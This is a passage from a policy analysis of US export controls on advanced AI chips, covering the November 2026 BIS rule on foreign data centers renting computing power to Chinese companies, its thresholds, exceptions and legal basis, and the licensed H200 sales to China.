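Opponents of new restrictions reply that a rented chip is safer than a sold one, because the host can monitor the tenant and end the service the same day, whereas nobody can cut off a server in Shanghai that way. Datasection has the right to cancel if Washington changes the rules, which shows that even a large deal can include the power to end service.

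The argument is sound for the hardware, but it assumes that the host knows who the tenant is and wants to act. The Malaysian data center used by the engineers with suitcases knew who they were, and it asked them to conceal their identity behind a local company. A host also loses income when it cuts off a good customer. By the time anyone becomes suspicious, the tenant may already have downloaded the finished model. Monitoring is more useful against a customer who needs the chips every day, such as to run a service for millions of users, than against one who needs them for a single three-month training run.

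These objections support mandatory customer checks more than a complete ban. The rules could require a host to identify the real tenant, record how much computing it uses, and get permission above a certain amount. The 2024 proposal included the first of these duties for American companies, and either version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS extend all three abroad. Such a system would preserve the advantage that defenders of rental praise, but it would need inspectors whom hosts could not easily fool.

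American policy on sales weakens the case for banning the rental of some chips. BIS opened H200 sales to China to case-by-case review the day after the House vote. If the government will let a Chinese company own an H200, it has less reason to object when the same company rents one in Japan, where its owner can switch it off. This reasoning does not apply to Blackwell chips, which BIS was not allowing Chinese companies to buy.

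### Would restrictions send customers to Chinese suppliers?

The other main objection is that if Chinese companies can neither buy nor rent American chips, they will buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei can use the revenue to develop better ones. Jensen Huang made a similar argument about sales in May 2025, when he called the chip controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. He had an obvious commercial interest, and a fall in Nvidia's share after the government restricted sales doesn't show what would happen if it also restricted rental.

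The Chinese government is already pressing companies to use domestic chips, regardless of US policy on cloud access. But those chips are slower and use more electricity than Nvidia's, according to the Polish technology site Telepolis (*USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*), and Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia. Buyers who pay nearly double the American price for a smuggled B300 server evidently do not consider a Huawei machine an adequate substitute. In the short run, a limit on cloud rental would probably leave Chinese developers with less computing power, even if Huawei gained some orders.

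The long-term effect could differ, because guaranteed customers help a chipmaker pay for new designs and persuade programmers to write software for its products. Huawei's output also depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough advanced chips, and the United States tries to stop them through separate controls on chipmaking equipment. If those controls work, extra demand will mostly raise prices and lengthen waiting lists, but if they fail, the money that Chinese companies now spend on foreign clouds could help Huawei expand.

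A data-center operator outside China, for example in Malaysia, that depends on Chinese tenants might install Huawei chips to keep them, despite BIS's warning of May 2025. Datasection expected to have no trouble replacing its main customer, which suggests that operators with Nvidia chips can rent them to someone else while the chips remain scarce. The risk would grow if supply caught up with demand, because an operator with idle servers and a waiting Chinese customer would lose much more by obeying the rules.

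## The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its own rule on 16 November 2026, when Congress had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The rule requires a license to supply chips and servers to a foreign data center that rents enough computing power to Chinese companies, but it does not forbid the rental itself. BIS can therefore present the rule as a control on hardware, which it has long regulated, rather than on a service.

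The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This means Commerce did not draft the rule alone and may not have drafted it at all. WilmerHale takes the unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

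### What section 744.24 requires

The main provision, § 744.24 of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, or related software and technology. The supplier needs a license if it knows at the time that the item is going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there also count. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally such as Germany or Japan. Suppliers can't use license exceptions unless BIS specifically allows one, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

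Under the wording quoted by National Law Review, the license requirement depends on what the data center does, not on who will use the particular chip. If a Japanese data center already rents 800 H100s to Tencent, its supplier would seem to need a license for the next server, even if only a Japanese hospital will use it. One large Chinese tenant could therefore complicate every later purchase of advanced hardware for that site, including replacement chips.

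### The threshold in hardware

BIS defines aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of all covered chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 758th H100 takes a data center over the limit of 12,000,000 (12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96). BIS did not publish conversions from TPP to chip counts. The table uses National Law Review's estimates.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
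|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s or H200s | 126,656 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Three GB300 racks total about 11.7 million on this estimate. If the true rating were 3 percent higher, three racks would exceed the limit, so a host near the limit needs the manufacturer's exact figures.

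WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that one buyer could have received each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule. That allowance counted purchases, however, while the new limit counts the computing power available to restricted companies. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. The 95 H100 servers in the table need only about 1.4 megawatts, including the same allowance for cooling as in the Bangkok calculation.

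The large rentals that journalists have traced all exceed the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Tencent's reported 15,000 chips total about 720 million, or 60 times the threshold. The 300 servers used by the engineers with suitcases total about 38 million if they contained H100s.

The threshold makes it hard to train the largest models quickly, but a tenant with 757 H100s could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, in a little over four months they could perform as many operations as DeepSeek used to train V3. Matching GPT-4's training would take more than two years.

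TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to how much hardware a tenant can use at once, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A company that rents 757 H100s for three years gets more total computing than one that rents 2,000 for a year, but only the second company exceeds the threshold.

### Splitting a rental between sites or providers

Suppose a Beijing company wants 800 H100s and rents 400 in Osaka and 400 in Sydney from the same cloud company. Each site provides 400 × 15,832, or about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they provide about 12.7 million, which is above it.

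BIS adds the two sites together if they are "linked data centers". *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If the cloud company's software can move the tenant's jobs between Osaka and Sydney, BIS uses the combined total and the hardware supplier needs a license. If the sites share only an owner and a billing department, BIS counts them separately and the tenant stays below the limit at each.

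Many cloud companies fall between these cases. They connect their sites and copy data between them for backup, but let each customer decide where its programs run. It is unclear whether a connection that could balance workloads is enough, or whether the host must use it that way. A tenant might also write its own software to divide work between two sites that the host keeps separate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be technically difficult to apply and advises companies to document their method. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese companies from the rest.

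Suppose the Beijing company rents 400 H100s from a Japanese cloud company and 400 from an unrelated Australian one. Neither provides more than 6.3 million TPP, and their data centers aren't linked. Section 744.24 measures what a data center or linked group provides, not what one tenant receives from all its suppliers, so the arrangement appears to need no license under that section. The company could rent a total of 7,570 H100s from ten unconnected providers and stay below the limit at each.

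This seems to be the largest gap in the threshold, and it would be difficult to close because a host may have no way to find out what its tenant rents elsewhere. Splitting its demand does limit the tenant, which can't easily train one large model on chips in ten unconnected buildings. But it could train ten smaller models or run a finished one for customers in different regions.

BIS has some ways to respond. If a broker pools the servers of several providers and sells them as one service, the data centers may count as digitally linked. BIS can also notify a particular company that it needs a license for specified items. And the tenant may take up more than half of a small provider's computing power, in which case the older control in § 744.23 would apply, as BIS now interprets it.

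Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly settle whether a host must add up the computing power used by separate Chinese companies in the same data center. Four tenants with 200 H100s each would be far below the limit individually but above it together. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds to the uncertainty by describing the control in one place as covering access for "an entity" and in others as covering computing supplied to "companies". A cautious host would use the combined total, but it might then need licenses to serve dozens of small Chinese customers, even though none of them could train a large model.

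### Tenants who work for someone else

The threshold covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company. BIS says this includes renting to a customer from another country who trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. The rule therefore still applies to a rental through a Tokyo intermediary such as NowNaw if the real user is Chinese and the supplier knows it.

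According to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, the rule also covers customers who provide models for restricted companies. "Providing" a model is much vaguer than training one for a Chinese client, which the company doing the work can recognize fairly easily. Suppose a French developer runs its chatbot on 5,000 H100s in Norway and sells subscriptions to a company in Shanghai. If all 5,000 chips counted, one Chinese subscriber could create a license requirement. Counting only the computing used for that subscriber would be more sensible, because the threshold refers to access provided to or for restricted companies. The host in Norway would still have to learn about its customer's sales, which most hosting contracts don't require the customer to disclose.

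### When the use of a server changes

A data center might buy servers for German customers and later rent them to a Chinese company. BIS treats that change as an in-country transfer, so whoever owns or operates the hardware must get a license, even if they had no part in the original export.

BIS has also made it harder for an operator to claim ignorance. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone who supplies covered hardware without a license must notify the recipient of the 12 million threshold, explain that the recipient may need a license later, and tell it to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. The supplier must keep a record of this notice, which investigators could use as evidence of what the operator knew.

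An operator could face the same issue with an existing tenant. If a Shenzhen group buys a German company that rents 1,000 of the operator's H100s, the tenant will have a Chinese ultimate parent. Under the rule's wording, continuing the rental could then be a new restricted use, even though the machines and programs are the same. To be safe, the operator would have to track its customers' ownership throughout each contract.

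### Ninety days for existing rentals

The rule also covers rentals that began before it. Under § 744.24(b)(3), a data center that already provides a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the data center must have the license by then, not just apply for it, so it depends on BIS to decide in time.

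BIS does not define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold, which is the natural reading because no other number is available. The firm sees a bigger problem in the rule's failure to say which prohibition the license would lift. An in-country transfer requires a change in end use or end user. A host that keeps the same Chinese tenant on the same chips has changed neither, so it may not break the law just by continuing after 17 February.

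BIS threatens such a host with "future export restrictions", which could ruin the business even without a fine or prosecution, because a data center that can't buy new chips or repair broken ones will gradually lose its customers. The operator can avoid this by cutting its restricted tenants' access below the threshold before the deadline, but Datasection would then have to replace nearly all of Tencent's reported demand.

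The rule separately gave suppliers 30 days to complete shipments under the old rules if the hardware was already on its way on 19 November.

### The exception for recommender systems

A host may provide any amount of computing power to a Chinese company without a license under § 744.24 if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users, based on factors such as their past behavior. A tool that decides which shoes an online store shows a customer would qualify, and so would one that chooses the next clip in a video app.

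The system must not generate text, images, video, software or other content, or contain a model that does. This could exclude many newer systems. If a store adds a language model that tells each customer why they might like the shoes, the system no longer qualifies. The exception would also end if the tenant used the same chips to train a chatbot at night, when fewer people shop.

According to Legal 500, anyone who relies on the exception must give BIS the Chinese company's name, the aggregate TPP provided and an account of the checks performed. This informs BIS about some large rentals that it doesn't license. But the reliability of a report depends on how accurately the tenant describes its programs. The same H100s can rank videos or train a language model, and a host that does not inspect its tenant's work may be unable to tell which they are doing.

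### Checking the customer's customers

Before selling a server, the supplier must find out what checks the data center performs on its own customers. The data center must learn who those customers are and whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS expects the supplier to obtain enough of this information to show that it did not know of a restricted use, and to provide that information on request. According to National Law Review, BIS wants the ownership check to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spinoffs and corporate restructurings.

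Suppose Dell receives an order from a data center in Japan. Dell asks for the results of the data center's checks on its customers, and the data center refuses because its contracts are confidential. Under the rule, the refusal is a warning sign, and BIS presumes that Dell knows the servers are for a restricted use. Dell must either resolve the concern before shipping or apply for a license. The same presumption applies if the data center is willing to answer but never collected the information.

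The older rules gave suppliers a reason to ask few questions. A supplier could hope to argue later that it had known nothing, although BIS could already infer knowledge if the supplier had deliberately avoided the facts. Under the new rule, missing information counts against the supplier from the start. Data centers also have a reason to cooperate, because a refusal can delay their orders.

The presumption is less useful when a data center's operator lies. The operator of the Malaysian data center that had its Chinese tenant rent through a local company could have given a supplier a complete but misleading answer. Asking who ultimately owned the local company might have exposed the arrangement, unless the operator forged that information. The ordinary knowledge test would then apply to the supplier.

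The check a host must make is also broader than the license requirement. The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while the check also covers direct and indirect ownership or control. A Singapore company with a Chinese investor could therefore show up in the check without counting as a restricted company. Holland & Knight sees signs that BIS wants suppliers to consider control as well as ownership when they identify the ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering companies owned or controlled by people in China. That seems broader than BIS's own description, but a supplier could reasonably decide to resolve any sign of Chinese control before shipping.

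### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement applies regardless of the amount of computing power or its use. If a Singapore university orders a workstation with a single H100, the seller needs a license. The recommender exception does not apply here because it covers only the data-center control.

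BIS reviews these applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's own export controls work, and how closely that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian buyer could therefore have trouble getting a license because of its government's record, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong.

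The license requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there. Microsoft, for example, could receive servers at its Malaysian data center without a license, while a Malaysian cloud company would need one for the same machines. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

To use this exclusion, the supplier must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can compare these reports with what it finds during inspections. But a company with an American headquarters is not necessarily honest. Hao Global, which pleaded guilty in the Texas smuggling case, was based in Houston.

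The exclusion also leaves the data-center control in place. WilmerHale notes that § 744.24 contains no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies. If Microsoft rented Alibaba 800 H100s in Malaysia, the rental could require a license even though Microsoft had received the servers without one.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion. Some of these countries have no law requiring their governments to enforce American restrictions.

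The same five-country list affects chip designers. A Chinese company could try to get AI chips by designing them itself and having a foreign factory make them, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from such a designer is not a controlled data-center chip. It also requires a license for certain chips if their designer has neither of two recognized statuses. Holland & Knight expects this to disrupt some Israeli designers immediately, although Israel is not on the list.

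### The United Arab Emirates

Holland & Knight reports that the rule also created a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary and the other law firms' accounts name only the other five countries.

The UAE was already in Country Group D:4 when BIS extended its chip controls to that group in 2023. Morrison Foerster says the new rule restores the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Suppliers therefore probably needed a license for the UAE before November 2026 and still need one. Holland & Knight describes the requirement as new, but this is unconfirmed. The rule may have added special terms for approved Emirati buyers.

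### Data centers in the United States

A Chinese company can still rent computing power from a data center in Virginia without triggering § 744.24. A chip installed there has not been exported, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the rule by its terms does not cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States.

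A Chinese developer's Japanese host may need a license for 800 H100s, but the developer could rent the same chips in Virginia and download the trained model. BIS has also removed ECCN 4E091, the unenforced control on the weights of very large models. If the rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, the chips' location should make little difference.

There are some reasons to treat American data centers differently. Investigators can obtain records more easily from a host in Virginia than from one in Malaysia, and smuggling servers into the country is not a concern. Existing restrictions on helping foreign weapons and military-intelligence projects also apply. But the new rule does not replace BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal, which would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers.

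It is also unclear how to count a rental that combines an American site with a foreign one. If a tenant rents 500 H100s in Virginia and 300 in a linked data center in Tokyo, the foreign chips alone are below the threshold but the total is above it. BIS refers to foreign data centers when it explains the control, which favors counting only the Tokyo chips. But the concept of linked data centers is meant to count machines that work together, which favors including the Virginia chips as well.

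### Can BIS restrict a rental without a new law?

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule, because the Export Control Reform Act does not mention remote access and BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the law.

BIS's legal case is strongest when a supplier ships a new server to a foreign data center. The shipment is clearly an export or reexport, and BIS has long restricted shipments because of what the recipient will do with the goods. For example, a company needs a license to ship a machine tool to a missile factory, even though the factory, not the company, will make the missiles. On the same reasoning, BIS can require a license for a server because the recipient intends to rent it to a Chinese company.

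BIS has a weaker case when the server is already in place and the host takes on a Chinese tenant. It can point to its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in end use. But the host still owns and operates the machine, and the tenant receives only a service. A court would have to decide whether Congress meant a transfer to include a change of customer on a server that has not moved.

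The 90-day requirement for unchanged rentals is the hardest part to defend as a control on hardware, because there is no new shipment and the use is the same as before. BIS may answer that it is only warning these hosts about its future export decisions, which it clearly has the power to make. That would be a stronger legal position, but it would mean the deadline is less binding than it sounds.

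BIS's support for the bill is useful evidence for opponents, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power to issue the rule. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, because a clear statute prevents lawsuits. BIS's old advisory opinions on rented computing don't necessarily contradict the rule either. According to Legal 500, BIS has greatly narrowed its old position on cloud services but not entirely reversed it, since renting ordinary computers is still not controlled.

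Companies will have difficulty challenging the rule in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute businesses normally use to overturn regulations. They can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge may be more likely to hear those arguments when BIS tries to punish someone. Few hosts that depend on Nvidia for deliveries will want to risk a penalty to test the law.

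### Did the 2023 rule already cover large tenants?

The other dispute concerns § 744.23(a)(3), the November 2023 control on shipments "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments delivered to such a company. BIS reads it as also covering hardware that a Chinese company buys through others, and hardware in a data center where the company uses more than half of the computing power.

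This test and the new threshold can produce different results. The examples below assume that a single Chinese tenant rents servers in a country outside the group of five, and that each server has eight H100s.

| Servers rented by the tenant | Servers in the data center | Tenant's aggregate TPP | Tenant's share | License needed under § 744.24? | License needed under § 744.23, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
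| 50 | 500 | 6.3 million | 10% | No | No |
| 60 | 100 | 7.6 million | 60% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 12.7 million | 10% | Yes | No |
| 100 | 150 | 12.7 million | 67% | Yes | Yes |

A host therefore can't comply just by keeping its Chinese tenants below half of its capacity. If it rents 4,900 of the 10,000 H100s in one data center to a Chinese company, the tenant's share is under 50 percent, but the aggregate TPP of the rented chips is more than six times the new threshold.

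BIS can reasonably argue that the word "for" covers purchases made through an intermediary. If Tencent pays a Japanese company to order servers for it, the supplier is delivering them for Tencent in the ordinary sense, whoever takes delivery. The argument is weaker for an ordinary lease, because a cloud company usually buys servers for its own business. The phrase "for an entity" also does not include the 50 percent threshold.

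BIS's conduct also counts against its interpretation. Its May 2025 guidance on training models for Chinese customers covered only weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so a reader could easily conclude that a large commercial rental was lawful. BIS could reply that the guidance concerned a separate restriction, which would still matter for tenants renting less than half of a data center. That is possible, but it does not explain why BIS waited three years to announce the 50 percent test.

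Other lawyers also have doubts. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "significant but contestable", and Jones Day describes the rule as addressing a gap. If § 744.23 already covered the largest tenants, the gap was smaller than most companies thought. The two provisions are still compatible, because the new rule also covers a tenant that uses a small share of a very large data center.

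The dispute matters most to the companies that supplied hardware for rentals such as those in Jakarta and Osaka. BIS says that anyone who violated § 744.23 "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Reporting can reduce a penalty, but it also gives BIS the company's records and may seem to concede that BIS's reading is correct. A supplier that doesn't report can still contest that reading, but it risks a harsher penalty if BIS later learns of the sale and its reading is upheld. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove that the supplier knew its conduct was illegal, which would be difficult when lawyers disagree about whether it was.

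### Reactions

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is the ministry's term for the United States applying its laws to dealings abroad. The term is accurate for some of the rentals, because the rule can require a Thai host to get American permission to serve a Chinese customer even though neither company is American. But the United States has claimed the same kind of authority over resales of its hardware for decades, and the rule depends on American technology in the chips.

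The Chinese commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The ministry did not name any and said it still hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation.

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes". VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* also reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule's timing to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia the week before. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, described the rule as a hasty product of political pressure and rivalry between departments in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing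 China's access to AI chips*. The same article cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the rule through, which is consistent with BIS's statement about who wrote it. A rushed draft would help explain why the rule leaves "significant volume" undefined, though none of these accounts establishes that the rule is a bad one.

Companies can ask BIS to change the rule, though they must comply in the meantime. The 60-day comment period ends on 18 January 2027, a federal holiday, which may be why some law firms give the deadline as 19 January. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as subjects for comment.

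## Licensed sales of H200 chips to China

BIS approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to companies inside China in the same year that it restricted rentals abroad. Most of the debate concerned the H200, a version of Nvidia's H100 with the same TPP but more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and that AMD could sell its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026.

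### What an exporter has to promise

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes chips eligible for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both. BIS seems to have set the limits just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,919 and a bandwidth of 6,000.

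The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia ships an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS still presumes it will refuse the license. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States and then to China, and the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff on the way. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips take this route.

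During the stop, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claimed. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale. This test would detect a mislabeled B200, but it provides no information about the buyer.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The total volume of a chip model exported to China and Macau also can't exceed half the volume that customers in the United States have received since its launch.

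The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access to them. It must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended tenants located or headquartered in China, Russia or six other countries.

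A cloud company must promise that neither it nor its tenants will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this promise bars tenants from publishing their models for anyone to download, which many Chinese developers routinely do. The rule has no exception for this. The cloud company must also prevent military users from using any model trained on the chips. It could fairly easily refuse to rent servers to an army institute, but it would struggle to recognize an officer using a public chatbot.

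BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for Shenzhen than for a subsidiary in Singapore, even though American inspectors could inspect the chips more easily in Singapore.

### From 3.4 million requests to a few deliveries

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent.

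Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, which was all they had requested. Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. AMD's approvals for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi total about 225,000 chips. If these are all the same model, AMD must send at least 450,000 to American customers before it can ship them all under the cap.

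Critics focused on Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 31 percent of the approved chips and are on a Pentagon list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But Business Today points out that only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the licenses. Tencent's share is 17 percent. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, quickly withdrew them, and listed them again in June. The Pentagon's list also uses a different test from the export rules, so a company can be on it without counting as a "military end user" under the EAR.

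A license doesn't guarantee a shipment, because the buyer may cancel, the seller may lack stock, or another government may stop the goods. In 2021, when Congress released similar data on sales to Huawei, the Commerce Department said exporters used about half of all licenses, according to Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*. Licenses were generally valid for four years, so an approval unused after six months may still lead to a shipment.

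Very few of the approved chips had shipped by summer. About 10 companies had clearance for the H200 by May, but none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His statement is compatible with the committee's data, which cover permissions rather than shipments.

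Sales then grew, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026) cautions that this figure covers all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200 and the weaker H20. Reuters' sources put the H200's price in China at about $27,000 in December 2025, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. The table uses that price to estimate the number of chips.

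| | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | House committee data |
| US approvals in the same period | 879,868 | House committee data |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | Two unnamed people cited by Reuters |
| H200s China might admit in total | fewer than 200,000 | July report by The Information, a news site |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, late July to late October 2026 | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion divided by $27,000 |

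The Hong Kong figure comes from a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and is hard to reconcile with the rest. Kessler's July statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026), so almost all 600,000 chips would have had to arrive in less than four months. They would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported for that quarter. Nvidia may still own the chips and not yet count them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong. In December 2025, Reuters' sources gave the same number for Nvidia's whole stock of ordinary H200s.

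On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China", according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang has since returned as chief executive.

### China's own limits

The Chinese government has restricted H200 purchases because it wants companies to buy domestic chips. It had not approved any purchases by late December 2025, when officials were considering making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that two Chinese agencies had also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many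 H200s they wanted and what for.

By July 2026, Chinese officials had told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should run the finished models on Chinese chips. Running models takes huge numbers of chips, but they need not be the best. The policy therefore suits the government, because it gives Chinese chipmakers steady orders and lets developers keep Nvidia's hardware for training, which Chinese chips do less well. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in the following months.

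If the reported ceiling of 200,000 is right, China would admit less than a quarter of the chips BIS approved in six months, and its limit, rather than the American one, was holding sales back. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also placed orders worth over $35 billion for more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules.

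### The companies with empty offices

News reports often mention that BIS approved a company whose office was vacant. The earliest account seems to be a September 2026 New York Times investigation, carried by The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. It concerns Maginfra, a government-owned company founded in 2025. A reporter who visited its listed address found a small locked room with empty desks, and workers on the floor said they had never seen anyone use it.

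In November the newspaper described a second case, New Matrix, in an article published in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). New Matrix's listed address in Beijing was an unfinished space with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the building's managers had no record of the company. It had moved its registration there only that autumn, after BIS had approved the company.

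BIS apparently approved both companies to assemble H200s into servers for other customers, so neither seems to have been the final buyer. They would do this work in a factory, and an empty office doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips. Neither article shows that either company received H200s.

Analysts believe Maginfra is an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List, because the two share personnel and patents. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. The January rule excludes companies that are themselves listed, and neither Maginfra nor New Matrix was. But BIS had set up case-by-case review to consider more than whether a company's name is on the list, and a reporter with access to Chinese company records found these connections.

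BIS approved about 24 companies in all, including Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary, according to UDN's *美准中企經手輝達晶片 紐時揭兩公司辦公室空蕩、背景關係可疑*, a Chinese-language account of the November article. A BIS spokesperson said the agency carefully examines the security risks of every application. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

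### The case for selling

Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had made the same point in November 2025, saying that America must be "the platform of choice for every commercial business, including those in China", according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*. The aim, as in the debate over rental, is to keep Chinese customers from turning to Huawei. The United States can still withhold its newest chips.

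At $27,000 each, the 879,868 approved chips would be worth about $24 billion, and the government's 25 percent would be about $6 billion. The sales Nvidia reported for the October quarter would bring in at most about $600 million.

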